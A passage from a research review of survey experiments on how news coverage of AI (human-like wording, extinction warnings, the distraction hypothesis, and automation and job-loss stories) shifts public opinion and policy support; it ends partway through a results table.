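The neutral packets tested a common criticism of AI journalism, that describing AI systems as thinking or deciding leads readers to overestimate what the systems can do. Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of each neutral packet. One version of an article said nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said nobody understood the mechanisms behind them.

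Within one session, people responded to what an article said about AI's dangers, but hardly at all to whether it described the system as a tool or as something that thinks. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2, and was inconclusive on the last. They allow that human-like wording could still matter over years of reading.

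People who read the warnings also used more human-like language when they described a picture of a chatbot conversation. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.67 is below their own threshold for moderate evidence.

Earlier experiments varied whether the message was favourable to AI. In March 2020, before ChatGPT was released, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 US adults a definition of AI (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it could spell the end of humanity, and some read both statements. Everyone then answered three questions about whether to develop, fund or ban AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4.

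Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, a standardised effect of 0.17. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read only the definition. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55. Pictures of film villains such as the Terminator had no clear effect by themselves, but they seemed to strengthen the effect of the frightening sentence. Average support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the villains with the frightening sentence to 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with pictures of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri.

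Longer texts can shift opinion more. In a US survey experiment in May 2024, some participants read only a definition of AI, while others also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either its benefits or its risks. Readers of the article on risks rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.80 of a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than the definition group did. The article on benefits raised the ratings by 0.40 of a point. The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the definition group had no such check, so the remaining article readers were probably a little more attentive.

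Readers can also find an article alarming without changing their minds much. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) asked 1,151 people to read a short mock news article about cobots, robots that work alongside people in factories. The participants were chosen to match the German working population by age and gender. Each article was positive or negative about either workers' autonomy, their safety or their jobs.

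Participants easily noticed the slant, rating the two kinds of article 69% apart on a scale from negative to positive. But their average ratings of the overall value of cobots were close, at 60.0% after a positive article and 56.8% after a negative one. Perceived benefits differed by 2 points and perceived risk by about 6. The article's subject hardly affected the overall rating, so a story about lost jobs had roughly the same effect as one about accidents.

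*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a study of 2,142 Americans, found that participants became more optimistic about AI's environmental impact and less supportive of regulation after receiving positive messages. News coverage that praises AI may therefore reduce support for regulation, even if it never mentions regulation.

### Counting only the people whose fear rose

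Several of the best-known tests of extinction warnings had no comparison group. In such studies, the way researchers count changes in opinion can produce an apparent effect where there is none.

Suppose 100 people estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, watch a video that persuades nobody, and then estimate again. Few of them have an exact figure in mind, so by chance 30 give a higher number, 30 give a lower one and 40 repeat their first answer. A researcher who subtracts the falls from the rises gets zero. A researcher who counts only the rises, and treats the falls as "no effect", reports that the video raised awareness in 30% of viewers.

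Alexia Georgiadis tested the effect of single videos and news articles about the dangers of AI in a 2023 study for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that campaigns to reduce existential risks. According to the organization's *Paper Summary*, ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults each saw one video or article. Before and after, they ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher the second time or named it for the first time. Between 26% and 64% of each group met this test, depending on the item, and the average was 40%.

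Chance explains less of this than the invented example might suggest. Only people who named AI the first time could drop it or move it down their list, and about 7% of participants in this round did so. If the videos and articles had no effect, about as many people would have added AI as dropped it, so chance could account for rises among about 7% of participants, well short of 40%.

A bigger problem is that the question did not separate persuasion from recall. Participants had just read or watched an item about AI as a threat to humanity when they were asked what could wipe out humanity. Those who named AI had paid attention and may have been persuaded, but someone who thought the item was nonsense could still have remembered it and put AI on the list.

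Georgiadis also applied the rises-only rule to probability estimates, where it is more misleading because nearly everyone can move in either direction. When a reader objected under the summary, the Observatory replied that the full study also reports average changes. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% across the 500 participants. This is better evidence than any count of rises that people's answers really shifted, because random ups and downs would largely cancel out in an average. Without a comparison group, it is still unclear how much of the shift came from persuasion and how much from people giving the answer they thought was expected.

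In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven more groups of 50 Americans. By the same rule, about 30% to 52% became more aware. Average estimates of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The largest rise in estimates followed an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI.

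The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because an item from *The Economist* scored 52% on awareness and two from Fox News scored about 30%. But each group had only 50 people, too few to rank the outlets with much confidence. The 95% confidence interval for that 22-point gap runs from roughly 3 to 41 points, and comparing the best and worst of seven items exaggerates the difference. The items also made different arguments. The Fox News video raised estimates of the risk of extinction by around 8 points, about as much as the item from *The Economist*.

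### Arguments with and without replies

Four informal polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, show how much people's estimates of AI risk move for no obvious reason. The polls, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, surveyed about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was, and estimated again.

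In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Under the Observatory's rule, that would be a 20% effect, but subtracting the people who lowered their estimate leaves 5%. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. If the roughly 175 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the poll is weak evidence that the arguments moved anyone.

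One of the eleven texts was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates. Evidently some people rated how reasonable a text sounded, regardless of whether it concerned extinction.

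Some individual answers made little sense as reactions to an argument. One participant rated a text 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The answer format also affected the estimates. People changed theirs more often, in both directions, when they used a slider, presumably because it is hard to select the same number twice. They also gave lower initial estimates when they chose from buttons, two of which were for probabilities under 5%.

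The text about expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, which is surprising because campaigners constantly cite worried experts. One reader suggested that the text may have reassured many participants, because it said that experts give extinction a substantial chance, for example 5%, and these participants had already given a higher figure. If so, a newspaper that reports a 5% risk of extinction could alarm readers who had never considered the possibility and calm those who had guessed 20%.

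Counterarguments seemed to matter more than anything else AI Impacts varied. The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall. AI Impacts acknowledges that this comparison is rough, since it compared separate polls without randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments or not, and 40 people is a very small sample.

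Even so, the direction of the result is a reason for caution about the other studies, which mostly showed people a warning with no opposing argument. In the 2020 experiment, people who read both a hopeful sentence and a frightening one ended up with views close to those of people who read neither. This is only mildly informative, because each sentence alone had barely changed anyone's views. A better test would use articles long enough to have an effect on their own, and randomly assign some readers to also see a rebuttal.

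The emotional tone of a message may also matter. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, reports that fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for how large people thought the risk was. Convincing people that regulation could work seemed even more important for gaining their support for it. A warning can therefore make people think the danger is greater without doing much to increase their support for regulation.

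### An evening at Harvard

A live talk gives a speaker more time to persuade and answer questions than a news item does. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

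About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, much less than the apparent 20-point jump in the median. The median is the middle answer when all 89 are in order, and on this scale it can't move by less than a whole range. If the middle of the audience is near the boundary between two ranges, a few people crossing it can move the median. Most of the audience, 54 people, chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

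Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to intervene could answer 70% and still think extinction from AI is unlikely, so the figure isn't comparable with extinction estimates from polls that don't include this assumption.

A split of 29 to 6 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move in either direction. This ratio is larger than a Bayes factor would be, because it compares chance with whichever tendency fits the data best. If all possible tendencies start out equally likely, the ratio is about 590, which is still very strong evidence that the audience's answers moved up during the event.

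People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who said they had heard a little about the arguments before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it. Similarly, in the New Haven television experiments, people who listed more objections to a story changed their priorities less. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who found the talk eye-opening may have been more inclined to say they had known little.

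The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and this rose to 96% afterwards. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% when asked a similar question that did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. People who choose to attend a talk on why AI will kill everyone are probably readier than most to believe it. But many started high, which may have left them less room to move, so it is hard to say whether a random group of Americans would have shifted more or less.

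The result could also be distorted because 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early unconvinced, the 89 who remained would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he and Kestin describe most of these limitations themselves and report the falls as well as the rises.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

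People who are asked the same question about extinction before and after watching a video on the subject will probably guess that the researchers expect a higher number the second time, and some people give one for that reason. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and note that anonymous answers reduce the pressure but don't remove it.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study that is especially weak evidence of a shift in opinion, because it didn't measure people's concern beforehand and had no comparison group. A hundred people, including 20 friends and family who had tested the survey, read one short text on catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then said it had made them more concerned. In the AI Impacts poll, where people gave a number before and after reading a similar kind of argument, only 20% gave a higher number afterwards.

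The texts and questions differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But better writing is unlikely to explain a gap of 59 points. Asking people whether a text changed them encourages them to say yes, which they can easily do even if their opinion is the same. Someone can also become more concerned without thinking extinction is more likely, and a question about probability would miss that change.

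The New Haven researchers avoided much of this by hiding their purpose and asking about several unrelated problems. A similar study of AI could place one story about chatbots and children in an ordinary news bulletin, then ask about crime, prices and several AI risks a day later. None of the AI studies here hid its purpose that thoroughly. Hou and colleagues came closest, because their five groups answered the same questions and most read nothing alarming, but those who read the warnings could still have guessed why they were given them.

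### How long the changes last

Nobody knows how long these changes last. Hou and colleagues, Kestin and Soares, AI Impacts and the Observatory all took their final measurements in the same session as the reading, video or talk. Bingaman and colleagues also measured only immediate effects. The television experiments, which measured effects after 24 hours, remain a stricter test.

In its first summary, the Observatory says that about half of such effects tend to persist, based on earlier research on other subjects. If that held for AI, the average rise of 6.8 points in its participants' extinction estimates would shrink to about 3.4. But the fraction could easily be different for AI, because someone hearing the extinction argument for the first time may forget it within days, or may keep noticing stories that seem to confirm it.

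An effect may fade on one measure and last on another. After watching a video about AI causing human extinction, a person might rate extinction as more likely for months but rarely think about it. A prompted question would then detect the change, but an unprompted one would not. Another person might remember the video whenever someone mentions AI, but have gone back to thinking extinction very unlikely.

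Repetition could also make up for the fading of each article's effect. That effect is small and may disappear in a week, but people who follow the news see dozens of articles about AI in a year. Hou and colleagues raise this possibility for human-like language, and it applies at least as well to warnings. An experiment could test it by sending randomly chosen people one article about AI a week for three months, sending a comparison group articles on other subjects, and asking both groups about AI again a month after the last article.

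## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Articles and talks about extinction can raise people's estimates of the risk, at least for an hour. Some critics object that attention to extinction reduces concern about AI's immediate harms, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. If it is true, a reader who starts to fear a machine takeover will care less about the software that rejected her job application.

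The objection became common in 2023, after hundreds of executives and scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender similarly argued that AI companies' research reports misdirect regulators to imaginary scenarios while existing systems contribute to wrongful arrests,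 wage theft and deepfake pornography.

Critics still argue that warnings of extinction crowd out other worries. Bender repeated the argument to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks.

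### Four premises

As a claim about the public, the argument needs four premises:

1. People and institutions can attend to only so many problems at once.
2. Stories about extinction take a large share of the attention that AI gets.
3. When a problem gets less attention, people become less concerned about it.
4. Governments and funders act on the problems that concern people most.

Suppose a newspaper has room for ten AI stories a month and replaces five about biased hiring software with five about extinction. Its readers hear less about biased hiring, worry less about it and stop writing to their representatives, who drop a bill on it. The bill could survive if the newspaper found room for more stories, or if readers kept worrying about biased hiring anyway.

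Nature's two reasons don't depend on public worry. Executives can dominate a parliamentary hearing, for example, whatever voters are afraid of. Evidence about public opinion therefore tests only the version of the objection in which frightened readers lose interest in immediate harms.

Some opponents reply that worries about AI reinforce each other. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that extinction could come about in many ways, so thinking about it draws attention to other risks too. Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that some measures, such as audits of AI systems, reduce both present and extreme dangers. An essay in Noema recommends focusing on present harms, partly because that could also help prevent existential ones.

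Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, objects to Nature's editorial on different grounds. The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. So extinction deserves attention even if it is improbable, and some loss of attention to other risks might be acceptable. Calling that loss a distraction assumes that extinction is too unlikely to deserve the attention. Surveys that show whether concern moves from one danger to another can't settle whether the shift is justified.

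### How much of the news is about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured how often the news covers different AI risks. The researchers collected English-language articles published by national news outlets between January 2022 and October 2024, and used the language model GPT-4o to find and sort the harms described. Of 16,312 articles from 27 countries that mentioned a negative effect of AI, 7.2% covered existential risks, 50.6% covered societal risks, which include job loss and election misinformation, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. An article could count in more than one category.

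Existential risks received a small share of coverage everywhere, with the highest regional share, 9.0%, in Europe and the Middle East. Right-leaning outlets covered these risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). Environmental harms received only 1.9% of the coverage, but nothing in the study suggests that extinction stories had displaced them.

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that extinction dominated AI news, at least until late 2024. But they do not measure prominence, because a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton and a short item on an inside page each count as one article. An average over 34 months can also hide a few weeks of heavy coverage of extinction, as in May 2023. Many articles were missing because they were behind paywalls or no longer online, and GPT-4o put about 15% of the harms in a test sample into a plainly wrong category.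 These problems could change the exact percentages, but they are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference between societal and existential risks.

### The finite pool of worry

Climate change researchers had already asked whether one fear displaces another. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber used it to explain why concern about climate change dipped after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and again during the 2008 financial crisis.

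Experiments support part of the idea. According to CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, makes it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Leaf Van Boven, the study's senior author, added that a risk seems less dangerous when people aren't paying attention to it. If so, people who stopped hearing about biased software might gradually stop minding it.

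Covid-19 was a much bigger test, because in early 2020 it gave almost everyone a new and urgent worry. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook fell by 80% that spring. Sharing recovered briefly during the autumn wildfires, then dropped again.

Worry about climate change held up much better than attention to it during the Covid-19 pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021). Their ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat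 to the world's future, and 33% chose Covid-19. Over the same period, the share of UK tweets that mentioned the climate fell by more than half.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An early version of the study reported the same pattern for terrorism. Sisco and colleagues, who include Weber, concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

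If people respond to AI risks in the same way, a wave of extinction stories would make them discuss biased software less without making them less concerned about it. But concern is less certain to persist for AI than for climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people in Britain, and opinions on familiar subjects tend to be stable. Few people have worried about chatbot companions for as long, so that concern may be easier to displace.

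Studies of other crises and places give mixed results. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* found that people saw air pollution as less of a risk during the pandemic, and that lower exposure to pollution didn't explain the change. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review studies in which climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. Support for action can weaken even where worry doesn't. In a survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues, which the review also describes, messages that mentioned Covid-19 or Russian military aggression left Europeans less supportive of climate policies than messages about climate alone.

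In Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 56% of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those whom the war had affected least. If people had a finite pool of worry, those most affected by the war would be expected to worry less about extreme weather. But the survey took place only once, and anxious people may give high answers to both questions, so it doesn't show that the war increased concern about the climate.

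### Three experiments on extinction headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test of the distraction hypothesis for AI, three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Nobody took part twice.

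In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, and a control group read none. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style.

In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. Hoes and Gilardi call this rating capability, but they realised it might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about likelihood (the chance that an outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three ratings.

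The table compares the group that read about extinction with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording their predictions before collecting data. With that many tests, we would expect three or four p-values to fall below 0.05, the usual threshold, even if no headline had any effect. The adjusted p-values correct for this. A value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.

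| Rating | Study and scale | Difference | P-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks, capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Immediate risks, capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
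| Immediate risks, capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate risks. Those ratings were instead higher in six of the seven comparisons, although only the increase in Study 1 was statistically significant after adjustment.

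The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, a drop of 0.42. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the result because 0.049 would have been almost identical evidence. The drop did not recur in Study 3, where the difference was slightly positive, and this is a better reason for doubt. The reported figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one.

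Chance may explain the disagreement, but the two studies also differed. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Contrast may also have affected the ratings. Someone who has just read about human extinction may rate the impact of biased software 6 out of 10 instead of 7 because they are comparing it with extinction, but they could still want the software fixed just as much.

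Hoes and Gilardi's text is more cautious than their title. They write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading. The experiments make a large effect on individual opinion unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

### Rating a danger and ranking it

Participants in the experiments considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and AI more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both about equally. The University of Zurich summarised the experiments by saying that respondents were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. However, none of these three ratings measured worry, which can differ from belief.

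A risk's own rating also can't show whether it has fallen in a ranking. Suppose someone rates job loss at 7 and extinction at 6.5, then raises extinction to 7.5 after reading the headlines. Extinction now ranks first, although this person is as concerned about jobs as before. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in their first two studies, but they judged the distraction hypothesis by the separate ratings. On average, immediate harms stayed well ahead on capability and likelihood, so the headlines probably changed few people's views of which harm is more likely.

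Because the control group read nothing, comparisons with it also can't show what happens when an extinction story replaces one about hiring software. Testing that would mean comparing readers of headlines about existential risks with readers of headlines about immediate ones. The test would also have to run for months, since reading five headlines once can't reproduce a subject's long absence from the news.

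The data are also from early 2024, more than two years before the insider warnings and polls of September 2026. People who now think extinction is close may worry less about other harms, or they may see each round of layoffs as an early sign of losing control. There is little newer evidence on this. Hou and colleagues found no sign that the catastrophic-risk packet they tested reduced fear of job loss, but it wasn't designed to test distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a September review, still relies on Hoes and Gilardi for its evidence against distraction in individuals. Independent replications seem to be lacking.

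### Newsrooms, politicians and research money

The headline experiments test whether people become less concerned about immediate harms when they read about extinction. They don't measure what editors leave out to make room for a warning, how politicians divide their time or which research gets funded. Limits are strictest in these areas, because a front page has a fixed size and a grant can be spent only once.

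Public concern probably has some influence on policy. *Credible Threat* found that people who felt more threatened by Covid-19 or climate change were more supportive of government spending on research to reduce the risk. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether governments act on that support.

Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that warnings of extinction had distracted governments from other AI risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 did emphasise existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues consider that natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than habitat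 loss. They add that funding for AI ethics organisations continued and public interest in the subject held steady or grew.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, said after Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared that the argument had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the campaign groups that influence policy, and thought events had supported neither claim. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since the Biden order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

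These examples show that governments did not ignore immediate harms. However, most of the examples are from 2023 and 2024, and they can't show how much more governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the paper is not a neutral assessment. The 2026 review also cites an opposing view from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The review treats the question as contested and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

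Writers also disagree about whether AI companies gain from frightening people. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy firms usually played down their risks, and that talk of extinction would be a dangerous tactic for a company that wanted less regulation, since it gives voters and politicians a reason to demand more. Kayser-Bril agrees that the AI industry is behaving differently from earlier industries but regards this as its strategy. Evidence about public opinion can't settle the disagreement, because a company might gain influence over how a law is drafted even while fear makes the law more likely to pass.

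Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about present harms might want regulators to make companies remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about existential risk might think this would achieve nothing. Even if every voter cared about both dangers, a regulator with a dozen inspectors would have to decide how much of their time to spend enforcing such a rule.

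## Coverage of jobs, AI companions and misinformation

Allaham and colleagues found that most news about the dangers of AI concerns harms more immediate than extinction. If coverage changes which danger people put first, far more stories could have led them to put one of these harms first than to put extinction first.

News about automation tends to make people more worried about jobs without changing what they want governments to do. Reports linking chatbots to teenagers' suicides have caused sudden jumps in public interest. Warnings about false news can make people distrust accurate news too.

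### Reading that machines will take jobs

In 2019 Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three studies in which she told Americans about the threat that automation poses to jobs. This did not make them want more retraining programmes or stop blaming immigration and trade for lost jobs, according to Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that participants kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the larger risk.

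In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) notes that participants revised their estimates of the threat to American jobs in response to the information, but their policy demands did not change.

Zhang and Anil Menon later ran a similar experiment on AI. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to read one of three forecasts that AI would replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts, taken together, raised worry about unemployment caused by technology but did not raise support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

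According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because people found it more credible. A significant result for only one date is weak evidence that the dates differed in their effect. Still, a reader in early 2024 could easily have dismissed a forecast of mass automation by 2026, and the same text with a date two years away might be more believable now.

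In an experiment Ladreit ran in August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read a short newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. One version gave no reason for the layoffs, and the other said that machines would take over part of the production. People who read about machines became more anxious about American jobs in general, but not about their own occupations. They were no more supportive of government intervention, and they were more likely to think the company was justified.

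Both versions described layoffs, so the experiment measured only the effect of blaming machines for them. It could not detect whether a story about layoffs increases support for government help whatever the cause. Support also had limited room to rise, because about three-quarters of the people who read the version that gave no cause already favoured retraining and financial aid.

If readers are more forgiving of layoffs caused by machines, companies have a reason to blame AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for layoffs that were really caused by poor results or earlier overhiring. It also finds that unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. A reporter who repeats a company's explanation could therefore make readers more afraid of AI and less angry with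 the company. This extrapolates from a story about a food factory, and people may judge a software firm that replaces its programmers more harshly.

### When the threat is personal

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, did find a change in policy demands. They asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years, and the average answer was 35%. They then told about half of the workers the average answer from people in the same occupation in a 2020 survey, which was lower than some workers' own estimates and higher than others'.

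Workers who got bad news wanted higher income taxes and a larger basic income, and said they were more likely to join a union, but they were no more willing to retrain or change occupation. The effect grew with the size of the surprise. When the figure exceeded a worker's own guess by 50 points or more, their preferred tax rate rose by 4 percentage points and their preferred basic income more than doubled.

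Few news stories give readers a number for their own occupation, let alone one 50 points worse than they feared. This probably explains much of the difference between Golin and Rauh's results and Ladreit's. Golin and Rauh call Zhang's earlier study inconclusive about policy preferences, while others take it as evidence of no effect.

An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen Americans and Germans scientific information about how automation was likely to affect work. The information reduced worry overall, but it changed policy demands in opposite directions depending on what people already believed about the future of work. The result also shows that coverage of automation can calm people if it reports the research.

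Policy views can change even when worry does not. In an experiment with 1,041 British adults, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found that people who tried generative AI felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, but became more supportive of progressive social policy.

### From a politician's speech to a petition

The largest of these experiments also measured willingness to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement in which a fictitious politician said that automation and AI would create jobs and raise productivity, that they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, or that the outcome was uncertain. A control group read no statement. All participants then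 said whether politicians should intervene, gave reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
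|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

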